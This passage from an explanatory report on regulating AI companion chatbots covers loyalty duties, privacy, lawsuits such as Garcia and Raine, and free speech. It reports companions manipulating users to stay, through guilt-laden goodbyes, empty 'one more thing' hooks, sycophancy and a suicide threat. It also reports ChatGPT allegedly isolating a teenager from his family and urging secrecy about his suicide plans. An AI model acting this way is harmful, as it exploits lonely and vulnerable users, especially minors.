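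Charging for the service wouldn't be disloyal. Lawyers often bill by the hour, which gives them a reason to work slowly. The law allows hourly billing but forbids lawyers to invent unnecessary work. A loyal companion company could charge Graham $10 a month and let him chat for four hours a day, as long as it didn't, for its own benefit, prolong his chats or make it harder for him to leave.

The duty could also protect Graham's access. At 4 cents of computing per hour, the figure from the earlier subscription example, he costs the company $4.80 a month, four times as much as someone who chats for an hour a day. The company might be tempted to make his companion duller to save money and call it a measure against dependence. Under a duty of loyalty, it would have to show that the change was for his good.

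The duty is harder to apply when it is unclear what Graham's interests are. A lawyer can usually ask a client what they want and follow their instructions, but a companion may have influenced what Graham wants. It would be paternalistic for the company to ignore his wishes, but if it simply accepted them, it could use them to justify its own conduct. Directors also owe duties to the business and its shareholders, so lawmakers would have to specify which duty comes first.

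### Companions as a public-health matter

The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, has published an argument for regulating AI companions through public health. A health regulator looks at effects across a population, so a design that has a small effect on each person can still matter if millions of people use it.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one. If the same rate held on a service with 10 million users, a warm model would produce about 435,000 more people with that pattern than a cold one. No doctor could tell which of them developed it because of the model, and most might be perfectly well, but a health regulator would have good reason to find out whether they were.

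This approach would require testing designs on people before release, following users afterwards, and giving an agency the power to order changes. It would be slow. The trial lasted four weeks and still couldn't show whether the pattern led to dependence, while a company can update its chatbot overnight. A regulator could reserve full trials for major changes, such as a new voice or persistent memory, and rely on regular surveys for the rest.

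A health regulator would compare people who chat as much as Graham does on different versions of the app, or on different apps, and check which groups were doing better a year later. It wouldn't need to decide whether Graham himself was dependent. If nightly notifications left heavy users more isolated, the regulator could require companies to turn them off for everyone. Graham might lose a notification that he enjoyed and that did him no harm. His statement that the companion helps would be one survey response among thousands.

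### The privacy cost

Finding out whether Graham is dependent means learning about his life, and much of the evidence is in conversations he believes are private. A company can detect some problems with little information. China's two-hour reminder requires only a clock, and records of when he logs in and out can show that he now chats until three in the morning. But the company has to analyse what he writes to learn that he has stopped calling his sister.

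Software can look for signs of dependence on a very large scale. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that the linked OpenAI and MIT studies used classifiers to check roughly three million voice conversations for five broad themes, including loneliness and dependence, and 20 more specific signs, such as pet names. Nobody has to read the conversations, but the results are still sensitive, because a label marking Graham as emotionally dependent could reveal more about him than most of his messages.

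A company can use the label to help dependent users, but it can also raise their prices because it knows they can't bear to leave. When Character.AI went bankrupt, its assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts. A file showing which of those users were most dependent would have been worth a good deal to an unscrupulous buyer. SB 1119 forbids companies to sell children's personal information gathered through a companion, but it doesn't give adults that protection. China's measures forbid companies to pass users' conversations to third parties without consent or legal authority, and require separate consent before companies train models on sensitive conversations.

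Safety duties can also require a company to keep information it might otherwise delete. Under SB 1119, if a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with a companion, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time. The records could be essential evidence for the family, but they also contain the child's very private writing.

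Some people will say less if they know that the company is watching. China's measures require companies to ask users for details such as a guardian or emergency contact. If Graham had named his sister, he might stop telling the companion how bad he felt, in case the company called her. He would then get less comfort from it, and the detector would have less evidence to work with. This is most likely among people who turned to a companion because they couldn't talk to anybody they knew.

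Companies could better protect privacy by running a dependence detector on the user's own phone and showing the result only to the user. A user could then learn that he mentioned his sister every week in the spring and hasn't mentioned her since June, without the company finding out. A regulator could study dependence through volunteers who agree to share their data, as Nguyen and colleagues did with donated transcripts, although volunteers may not be typical users. Neither method would let a company step in when a user was in immediate danger, so companies would probably still need access to conversations to detect crises.

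The simplest way to protect privacy is to prevent dependence through design. A company doesn't need to read users' messages to stop rewarding its model for long conversations or to let users leave when they say goodnight. A duty of loyalty could require both, and inspectors could examine the company's records instead of users' conversations. Detection would still find people who became dependent on a well-designed companion, but a regulator that began with design would have less reason to ask companies to monitor everyone else.

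## Lawsuits and consumer protection cases

People can sue AI companion companies, and governments can fine them, without a law specific to companions. American product liability and consumer protection law developed around cars, medicines and advertisements, and families and state attorneys general now use it against chatbot companies. These laws cover how a company designed and sold its product, so the evidence in a lawsuit can include training signals and test results that don't appear in a chat transcript.

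### Four legal theories

Claimants usually plead several theories at once, because each requires different proof.

| Theory | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unsafe and caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury |
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused the injury |
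| Unfair or deceptive practices | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, or harmed them in a way they couldn't reasonably avoid |

Liability for defective design is strict, so even a careful company can lose. In California, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The second test often depends on whether a safer design was available. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, one app never used manipulation to keep people talking, which would help a claimant show that a safer design was available.

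SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that strict liability traditionally covers tangible products, not services. Companies therefore argue that an app is a service. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts avoiding this argument by asking whether a particular feature works like a traditional component or safety mechanism. A claimant can then sue over a missing age check, for example, without proving that all software is a product.

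A failure-to-warn claim looks easier because few companion companies warn users about dependence, but the claimant must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. A defendant could cite the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which people who saw an AI label were just as easily persuaded as people who didn't.

Negligence claims are about the company's conduct rather than the product. Some claimants argue negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as proof of carelessness. Four of the first eight ChatGPT cases to seek joint handling in California rely on this argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

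Consumer protection law is the best legal tool against ordinary manipulation, because a government agency can act against a false claim without finding an injured user. The hook, an empty promise of "one more thing" when a user says goodbye, is deceptive. To call it unfair under federal law, an agency would have to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighs it. The hook kept people in the Jessie experiment for an average of 82 extra seconds. Agencies may add up small harms to many people, and 82 seconds for each of ten million users comes to about 228,000 hours, but a judge might not accept lost time as an injury.

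### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In a motion attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States.

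Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for real people, let them hold sexual conversations with a child, and released the app without adequate age checks or protections for suicidal users. Her suit also alleged that the chatbot urged Sewell to "come home" to it in their last conversation (Fortune, 2025).

The company expressed sorrow and added a feature that directs users to a suicide helpline when they type certain phrases. In court, it argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that Character.AI wasn't a product. Google said it had not built or run the app.

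In May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the free-speech argument at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character that tells a boy to come home is harder to classify, because the company designed the character to sound loving but a language model wrote the words.

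The ruling only allowed the case to continue. A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so she made no finding that Character.AI had contributed to Sewell's death, and no jury ever considered the question. Garcia's case was one of five family lawsuits settled in January 2026, on terms that are not public. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) counts the settlements as evidence that companion companies now face real liability.

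### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* blames five features of GPT-4o for making Adam dependent:

- a memory that stored intimate details and was on by default
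- human-like expressions of empathy
- sycophancy
- replies that prolonged the conversation
- constant availability

The family alleges that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew to more than 650 messages a day and that the chatbot drew him away from his relatives. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". He later wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden. The family also alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical information about suicide and offered to draft a suicide note.

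The family's evidence that a safer design was available comes from OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, these systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. ChatGPT did, however, refuse requests for copyrighted material. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family wants the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods.

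The family also blames changes to OpenAI's published rules for its models. In 2022, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to let users in distress feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a category that required extra care. The family argues that OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement.

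The complaint quotes the rules but gives them the interpretation most favorable to the family. The 2022 passage covered content that promoted or depicted self-harm, not every conversation about suicide. Under the 2024 passage, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources. OpenAI may have believed that cutting off a suicidal person was dangerous, wanted longer conversations, or both. Its internal discussions would show much more about its motive than the rules do.

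The testing evidence is more damaging. According to the family's account of OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when given one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. The acknowledgment doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of this problem or whether the problem caused Adam's death.

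OpenAI denies this. In its formal answer in November 2025, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family says that many of ChatGPT's replies contained no warning. Both claims about the replies could be true, since the record contains thousands of messages. A jury would have to decide how much weight to give the referrals to help if ChatGPT also helped him plan his suicide.

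The family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. TIME (2025) explains that this could increase the damages, but the family's lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics with reporters but said it continually refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*.

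In February 2026, a judge joined the case with 11 others against OpenAI. The company supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused challenges to the complaints and motions to compel evidence until a new judge took over. Five of the eight cases discussed in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026, the new judge was still approving the claimants' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

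OpenAI's defence in another case suggests which points it will contest. When a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The same argument would be harder to make about Adam if OpenAI's systems flagged his messages 377 times.

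### The eight-state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed a separate case in their own state's courts, but the cases share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

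The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They cite its encouragement of suicide and violence, its dangerous medical advice, and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

Manipulation is a secondary allegation in the states' case against OpenAI. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Keeping manipulation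 secondary is sensible because a state that accuses OpenAI of deception needs to show that the company's safety claims were misleading, and doesn't have to prove that a particular teenager became dependent.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Its claims include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, and it asked for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that sycophancy prolongs conversations, which gives OpenAI more data and makes users more likely to buy subscriptions. Florida has not yet proved that OpenAI designed ChatGPT for that purpose.

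OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry and has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. Fortune points out that all the states' examples may date from before that version. Common Sense Media has reported that some of the protections don't work as intended. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards could matter even if OpenAI has already fixed many of the problems the states describe.

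### The Federal Trade Commission and Replika

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive advertising, but *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most AI companions fall into a gap in federal regulation. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm.

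The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published findings by 6 December 2026. That isn't unusual, since a similar study of social media companies took nearly four years. The companies' answers could still help the agency if it later brings a case.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups filed a complaint asking the FTC to act against Luka, the maker of Replika. Mills reports that they alleged deceptive marketing, faked testimonials, and a design that exploited users' vulnerabilities to sell upgrades. The FTC has not announced any case in response. The allegation about upgrades is close to the behaviour that interests researchers, because it concerns a company using an emotional bond to get money.

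In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data, and poor explanations of how it used that data. These are findings rather than allegations, but they concern privacy, and the authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. Privacy law can still limit manipulation indirectly, because a company without a legal basis for processing what users confide can't lawfully use it to win them back.

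### What lawsuits can force into the open

A lawsuit can make a company disclose what it has already done, because during discovery each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Chambers notes that defendants may have to disclose internal tests and risk assessments even if they win. A claimant could therefore obtain the training and A/B testing records that outsiders need to work out why a companion behaves as it does.

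State investigators can demand similar records before they sue. New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on user engagement and retention in an investigation led by New York and California, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. But the public may never see such records, because courts often let companies keep commercial documents confidential and a settlement can end a case before trial, as Garcia's did.

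Cases against social media companies show that claims about design can succeed. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, SCOCAblog reports. The trial judge had rejected Meta's argument that the claims were barred by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children. Section 230 may protect AI companion companies less, because their own models write the replies.

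### Causation, settlements and bankrupt companies

A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. For emotional dependence, the research so far would rarely be enough. Statisticians estimate the share of cases that an exposure explains as follows:

share explained = (rate with exposure − rate without it) ÷ rate with exposure

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the possible early sign of dependence appeared in roughly 27% of people who discussed their emotions with a warm chatbot, compared with 18% of those who discussed politics with a cold one. The chatbot's warmth and the emotional topics together therefore account for one third of the cases in the first group ((27 − 18) ÷ 27), but "more likely than not" would require more than half. The sign also isn't a legal injury.

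The families in the death cases can show a jury what the chatbot wrote to one person, which is better evidence than an average across many users. California also lets a claimant win if the design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if depression or trouble at school contributed too. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a suicide, and OpenAI will point to everything else in Adam's life. A lonely adult like Graham, who has slowly lost touch with his sister, would have neither a shocking transcript nor an obvious injury. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by banning a behaviour outright, as New York has done for children.

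Settlements compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they don't bind other companies or establish what the law requires. Other judges can still follow the ruling in Garcia's case, though they don't have to. A government settlement can achieve more if it changes the product, as Meta's did, although its terms applied only to Meta.

A successful claimant also needs a defendant that can pay. Character.AI listed potential litigation liabilities among the causes of its bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, and injury claims are generally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy case. The two winning bids for the company's assets total about $52 million, which has to cover everyone the company owes. State attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny,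 *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026), but they can't increase the money available for claims. Garcia had also sued Google, but someone harmed by a small independent app may have nobody else to sue.

In *Issues in Science and Technology*, J. B. Branch suggests requiring high liability and insurance, as the United States does for oil shipping under a 1990 law. Insurance could pay injured users even after a company failed. An insurer would also have a reason to check how a companion responds when users say goodbye before setting the premium.

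## Whether governments should regulate relationship quality

Lawsuits and insurance mostly compensate people after a companion has hurt them. Rules made in advance could prevent some of the harm, but they also restrict products that many people enjoy. The case for them rests on five premises:

1. Some companions harm some users through the relationship itself, and not only through a single dangerous message.
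2. Those users cannot easily detect the harm or avoid it.
3. The market does not correct it.
4. The law can identify the harm well enough to act on it.
5. Acting does more good than harm.

The last two conditions can hold for some rules but not others. A ban on pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye might meet both, even if a ban on affectionate companions met neither.

### Whether the relationship itself does harm

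Sceptics can point out that most people seem to be fine. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, compares the fear that people will become addicted to companions with decades of similar fears about television, video games and social media. Teo and colleagues are more worried, but still write that most documented interactions with companions are harmless. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warm chatbots ended up no less healthy than people who used cold ones.

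But serious harm to a minority can barely change an average. If warm chatbots left 4% of people worse off by one standard deviation, a large effect, and did nothing to everyone else, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within that trial's margin of error. On a service with 10 million users, 4% would be 400,000 people. Researchers haven't shown that such a group exists, but the trial couldn't rule it out.

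Individual cases are better evidence for the first premise. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that threatened suicide if she left. The threat frightened her because of her bond with the character, and the same words from a chatbot she didn't know would probably have affected her much less. A few cases like this are enough to show that some relationships with companions do harm, but they don't show how common the harm is.

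It is also hard to predict who will be at risk. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop during the relationship, so a person who was doing well when they downloaded the app may be vulnerable six months later. They argue that a separate theory of harm is needed for AI companions because existing laws tend to treat vulnerable people as members of fixed groups.

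### Adult choice and paternalism

Many people think governments shouldn't be paternalistic toward adults by restricting their choices for their own good. Adults know that a companion is software, and they can delete it. Teo and colleagues point out that choosing a companion can itself be an exercise of autonomy, because it is one way people seek connection and work out who they are. Graham, the hypothetical 58-year-old who chats with his companion for four hours every evening, might reasonably resent an official who told him to call his sister instead.

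John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), allowed an exception. If a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the risk and wants to take it, he should be free to cross. Philosophers now call it soft paternalism to stop someone who doesn't know the risk, and hard paternalism to override an informed choice.

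A user who stays because a chatbot promises "one more thing" is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, because she wants to hear news that doesn't exist. A rule against empty promises therefore helps her do what she wants. So does a rule against training a chatbot to prolong conversations by whatever means work, since users can't see what the company rewarded in training. But a law that limited a user to two hours, after he had thought about it and decided he wanted four, would be hard paternalism.

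Supporters of a stricter law could reply that the companion has shaped what Graham wants, so his approval doesn't count for much. But spouses, churches and old friends also shape what people want, and if influence alone made a choice involuntary, hardly any attachment would be voluntary. A regulator would need evidence that the company had tricked or pressured Graham, and his attachment alone isn't evidence of that.

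The second premise is therefore strong for hidden tactics and much weaker for open ones. Pleas fall somewhere in between. Most people can see that a companion is begging them to stay, but many people in the Jessie experiment who politely answered a plea were still trying to leave.

### Whether the market corrects it

Companies respond to some complaints. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and the needy goodbyes in the fictional Companiona experiment made people want to quit. A later ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), recommends that policymakers encourage companies to regulate themselves through shared best practices.

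But competition discourages only practices that customers notice and resent, and the hook caused no detectable reputational harm. Competition also works badly when customers can't easily switch. Someone who changes phone company can usually keep their number, but someone who leaves a companion app generally loses the companion. The users with the most reason to complain may also be the most attached, and so have the most to lose by leaving.

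Governments could reduce this problem by requiring companies to let users take a companion's character and memories to another service. Competitors could then attract users by offering companions that behave better, and nobody would have to judge whether Graham's relationship was good. Moving the companion might not help much if a different model made it feel like a different person. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) draws on experience with social media and expects competition law and lawsuits to help against addictive design, but finds the effect of new legislation uncertain.

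### State neutrality

Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should be neutral between ideas of a good life. If a law required AI companions to provide good relationships, officials would have to decide what makes a relationship good. An official who believed that human company is always better would rule against a chatbot that a man had used to replace two brothers who belittled him, even if the man still stood by his decision years later.

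Some proposals have a milder form of this problem. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analyses 248,830 Reddit posts and finds that signs of behavioural addiction vary with the role a companion plays. It suggests stricter requirements for high-risk roles, such as romantic partners. This finding is a sensible basis for deciding which products to inspect first, but a weaker one for restricting romance between adults and software, because people who post about their companions on Reddit may differ a good deal from those who don't.

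Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, replies in *AI Companions and Family Law* that the law has never been neutral about relationships. Family law supports stable, positive relationships because they help children develop and people flourish, and it intervenes in abusive and neglectful ones. Huntington argues that the same public interests apply to AI companions because users experience the relationship as real and become vulnerable in it. Governments already encourage some companion relationships and restrict others. New York's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older adults, while the state has banned most companion-like behaviour towards minors.

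Huntington's argument is stronger for Ella, the invented ten-year-old, than for Graham, because the state has good reason to care how children develop but doesn't usually supervise a middle-aged man's friendships. Huntington also notes that people accept regulation more readily when it protects minors. For adults, a better answer to the neutrality objection is that the law can forbid certain ways of treating people without defining a good relationship, as it already does in relationships between humans.

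### Undue influence, coercive control and therapists

A friend can be dull, needy or a bad influence without breaking the law. But the law does intervene in some relationships where one person has power over another. Three kinds of intervention are possible models for regulating AI companions.

The doctrine of undue influence lets a court cancel a gift or contract that someone obtained through another person's trust. In the English case of *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave her property to its head, whom she had vowed to obey. The Court of Appeal presumed undue influence from the relationship, although it didn't find that the head had acted dishonestly. The woman lost only because she waited too long after leaving to ask for her property back.

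Under this approach, no one would have to prove what a company intended. Suppose a companion tells a lonely user that it will forget her unless she buys a $200 upgrade. A court could presume undue influence and ask the company to show that she bought the upgrade freely. Judges would first have to accept that a customer can trust a company's software in the way this presumption requires. The doctrine can also only undo transactions, so the user could recover her $200 but would have no remedy for the time she lost.

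Coercive control, a pattern of behaviour that dominates a partner or relative, has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Prosecutors must prove that the behaviour was repeated or continuous, that it had a serious effect on the victim, and that the defendant knew or ought to have known it would. Many of the individual acts, such as sulking after a partner has seen friends, are lawful. The offence shows that courts can judge a relationship over months, which critics of relational rules often doubt.

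The offence is a poor model in other respects. It applies only between people with a personal connection, and the penalty can be prison. An AI companion cannot lock the door or take its user's wages, as an abusive husband can. The Bennett School article proposes that emotional manipulation by an AI should have the same consequences as emotional abuse. That would make sense for a companion that threatened suicide whenever its user tried to leave, but hardly for one that said "leaving already?"

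The rules for therapists come closest to regulating the quality of a relationship. Therapists need a licence and may not have sexual relationships with clients. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires psychologists to end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. The profession requires this because a therapist who charges by the session has the same financial reason to keep a client as a companion company has to keep a subscriber.

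These duties suit companions sold as mental health support, for which both the Bennett School article and Huntington favour requiring something like a licence. But the duties don't suit Graham's companion, because Graham isn't a patient and few people would want a friend who had to end the friendship once it stopped being clinically useful.

Undue influence is probably the best fit for a product sold by a company, because it targets people who profit from trust. It needs adapting, though, because the woman in *Allcard* trusted the person who received her property, while a companion's user trusts the character and the company gets the money. Any duty therefore has to fall on the company. Lawmakers could also look at patterns of behaviour, as the coercive control offence does, and reserve therapists' duties for products that offer therapy.

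### The case against acting

ITIF argues that lawmakers overlook the benefits of companions. People can use them to try out sides of their personality they hide in daily life. Students can get help at their own pace from a tutor that doesn't judge them, and lonely people can find support when no friend is awake. A ban would take these benefits away from children who use companions well, while others would get around it with their parents' details or a VPN that hides their location. ITIF also thinks that duties of care and loyalty are so vague that companies would overreact and restrict companions for everybody.

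Ambrose adds that lawmakers are copying policies that didn't work for social media, and that nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of rules. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, warning labels and legal time limits, and warns lawmakers not to scapegoat sycophancy or rely on a story about addiction. Under Ambrose's proposal, parents could instead mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that signal, which would avoid collecting identity documents from adults. Ambrose also wants better parental controls, rules on conversations about suicide, and more research.

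The trade group CCIA also warns that strict rules could push minors towards foreign or underground companions that no American regulator can reach.

Several of these objections are good. Experiments support the scepticism about labels, and New York's age checks will inconvenience many adults. The worry about displacement is also realistic, because when ByteDance removed Doubao's characters in China, it sent users to another of its own apps.

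But a device setting protects only children whose parents turn it on, and Ella's mother didn't know there was a problem. Sycophancy is more than a scapegoat, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that it left people less satisfied with their real social interactions. ITIF does accept limits on virtual rewards that resemble gambling, because children can't tell that a company is manipulating them into spending more time or money. A companion's empty promise when a user says goodbye also works on people who don't see through it, so it is hard to explain why a law may restrict those rewards but not such promises.

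### What isolated people could lose

Without an AI companion, some people would have nobody to talk to. The Bennett School article cites an analysis of NHS data in which 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. It also reports that the UK Council for Psychotherapy has called for public investment in AI companions to relieve pressure on the health service. Teo and colleagues cite reports that talking to a chatbot may have helped prevent some suicides.

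A rule that made AI companions colder could hurt the people who have the least companionship. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that colder chatbots would give people less comfort but would not make them ill. However, the trial used a broad sample of adults, and isolated people might lose more. Governments should be wary of regulating warmth until someone tests how colder chatbots affect isolated people.

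Governments have much less reason to be wary of regulating how a companion responds when a user tries to leave, because a companion that lets Graham go at ten o'clock can be just as kind to him until then.

### Grief when a companion changes

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors. Later that month, Luka removed erotic roleplay from the app. Many users felt that their companion had become a different person. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. In a study that Huntington cites, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined the change and found that users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

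OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. No law required either step, so people who rely on companions can lose them suddenly even without regulation. A law could reduce these losses by requiring notice and a way to save the companion's character and memories.

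Regulators can also cause such losses. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties under New York's new law could include shutting down a chatbot. If a court shut down a companion because of how it treated children, thousands of adults might lose their companions too. A court should at least consider a narrower order first, such as one to remove minors from the service.

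Letting existing users keep a feature, as Luka did, spares them grief but leaves the most attached people with the old design. That compromise is reasonable for a trait they love, such as a flirtatious personality. It makes no sense for a tactic such as the hook, because hardly anyone would miss its empty promises. The grief also gets worse the longer governments wait, since more people become attached to the products already on sale. This favours early rules for new products and gradual changes to old ones.

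### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts apply a less demanding test to laws that regulate something else and affect speech only incidentally.

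American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, Character.AI compared its characters to those in video games, which have First Amendment protection (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). The company also argued that users had a right to receive what the characters said (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Garcia replied that speech requires a human who intends to communicate. She cited an earlier case in which judges declined to treat Blackie, a talking cat, as a person with constitutional rights (National Constitution Center, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

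Akin Gump's title overstates the ruling of 21 May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before an appeal court could rule on the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is now contesting the same defence in a suit over the Florida State University shooting.

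A chatbot doesn't need rights of its own for its output to be protected, because the company or the user may have them. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the argument that an AI company may be expressing itself when it decides what its chatbot can generate, as the Supreme Court has suggested a social network does when it decides which posts to ban. The legal scholar Larry Lessig, cited in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), disagrees, arguing that words an algorithm originates, without any individual having meaningfully programmed them in advance, shouldn't count as the speech of the algorithm's makers. On his view, a chatbot's plea would have a better claim to protection if staff wrote it than if it emerged from training, although the staff would be more to blame for it.

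The argument from users' rights is more convincing. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free-speech group, warns that without First Amendment protection, the government could control what information AI systems give people. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government that a state could, for example, forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders. These dangers are serious enough that courts will probably protect at least some chatbot output. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) also argues that the First Amendment covers chatbot output.

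Even if chatbot replies are protected speech, some could still be unlawful. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out to Bloomberg Government that governments can punish threats and incitement, which are also speech. In the same article, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh objected that emotional manipulation doesn't set chatbots apart, because most great literature is emotionally manipulative and *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide. Unlike a play, however, a chatbot can detect that a particular user is lonely and respond with pleas not to end the conversation.

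### Rules on design and rules on speech

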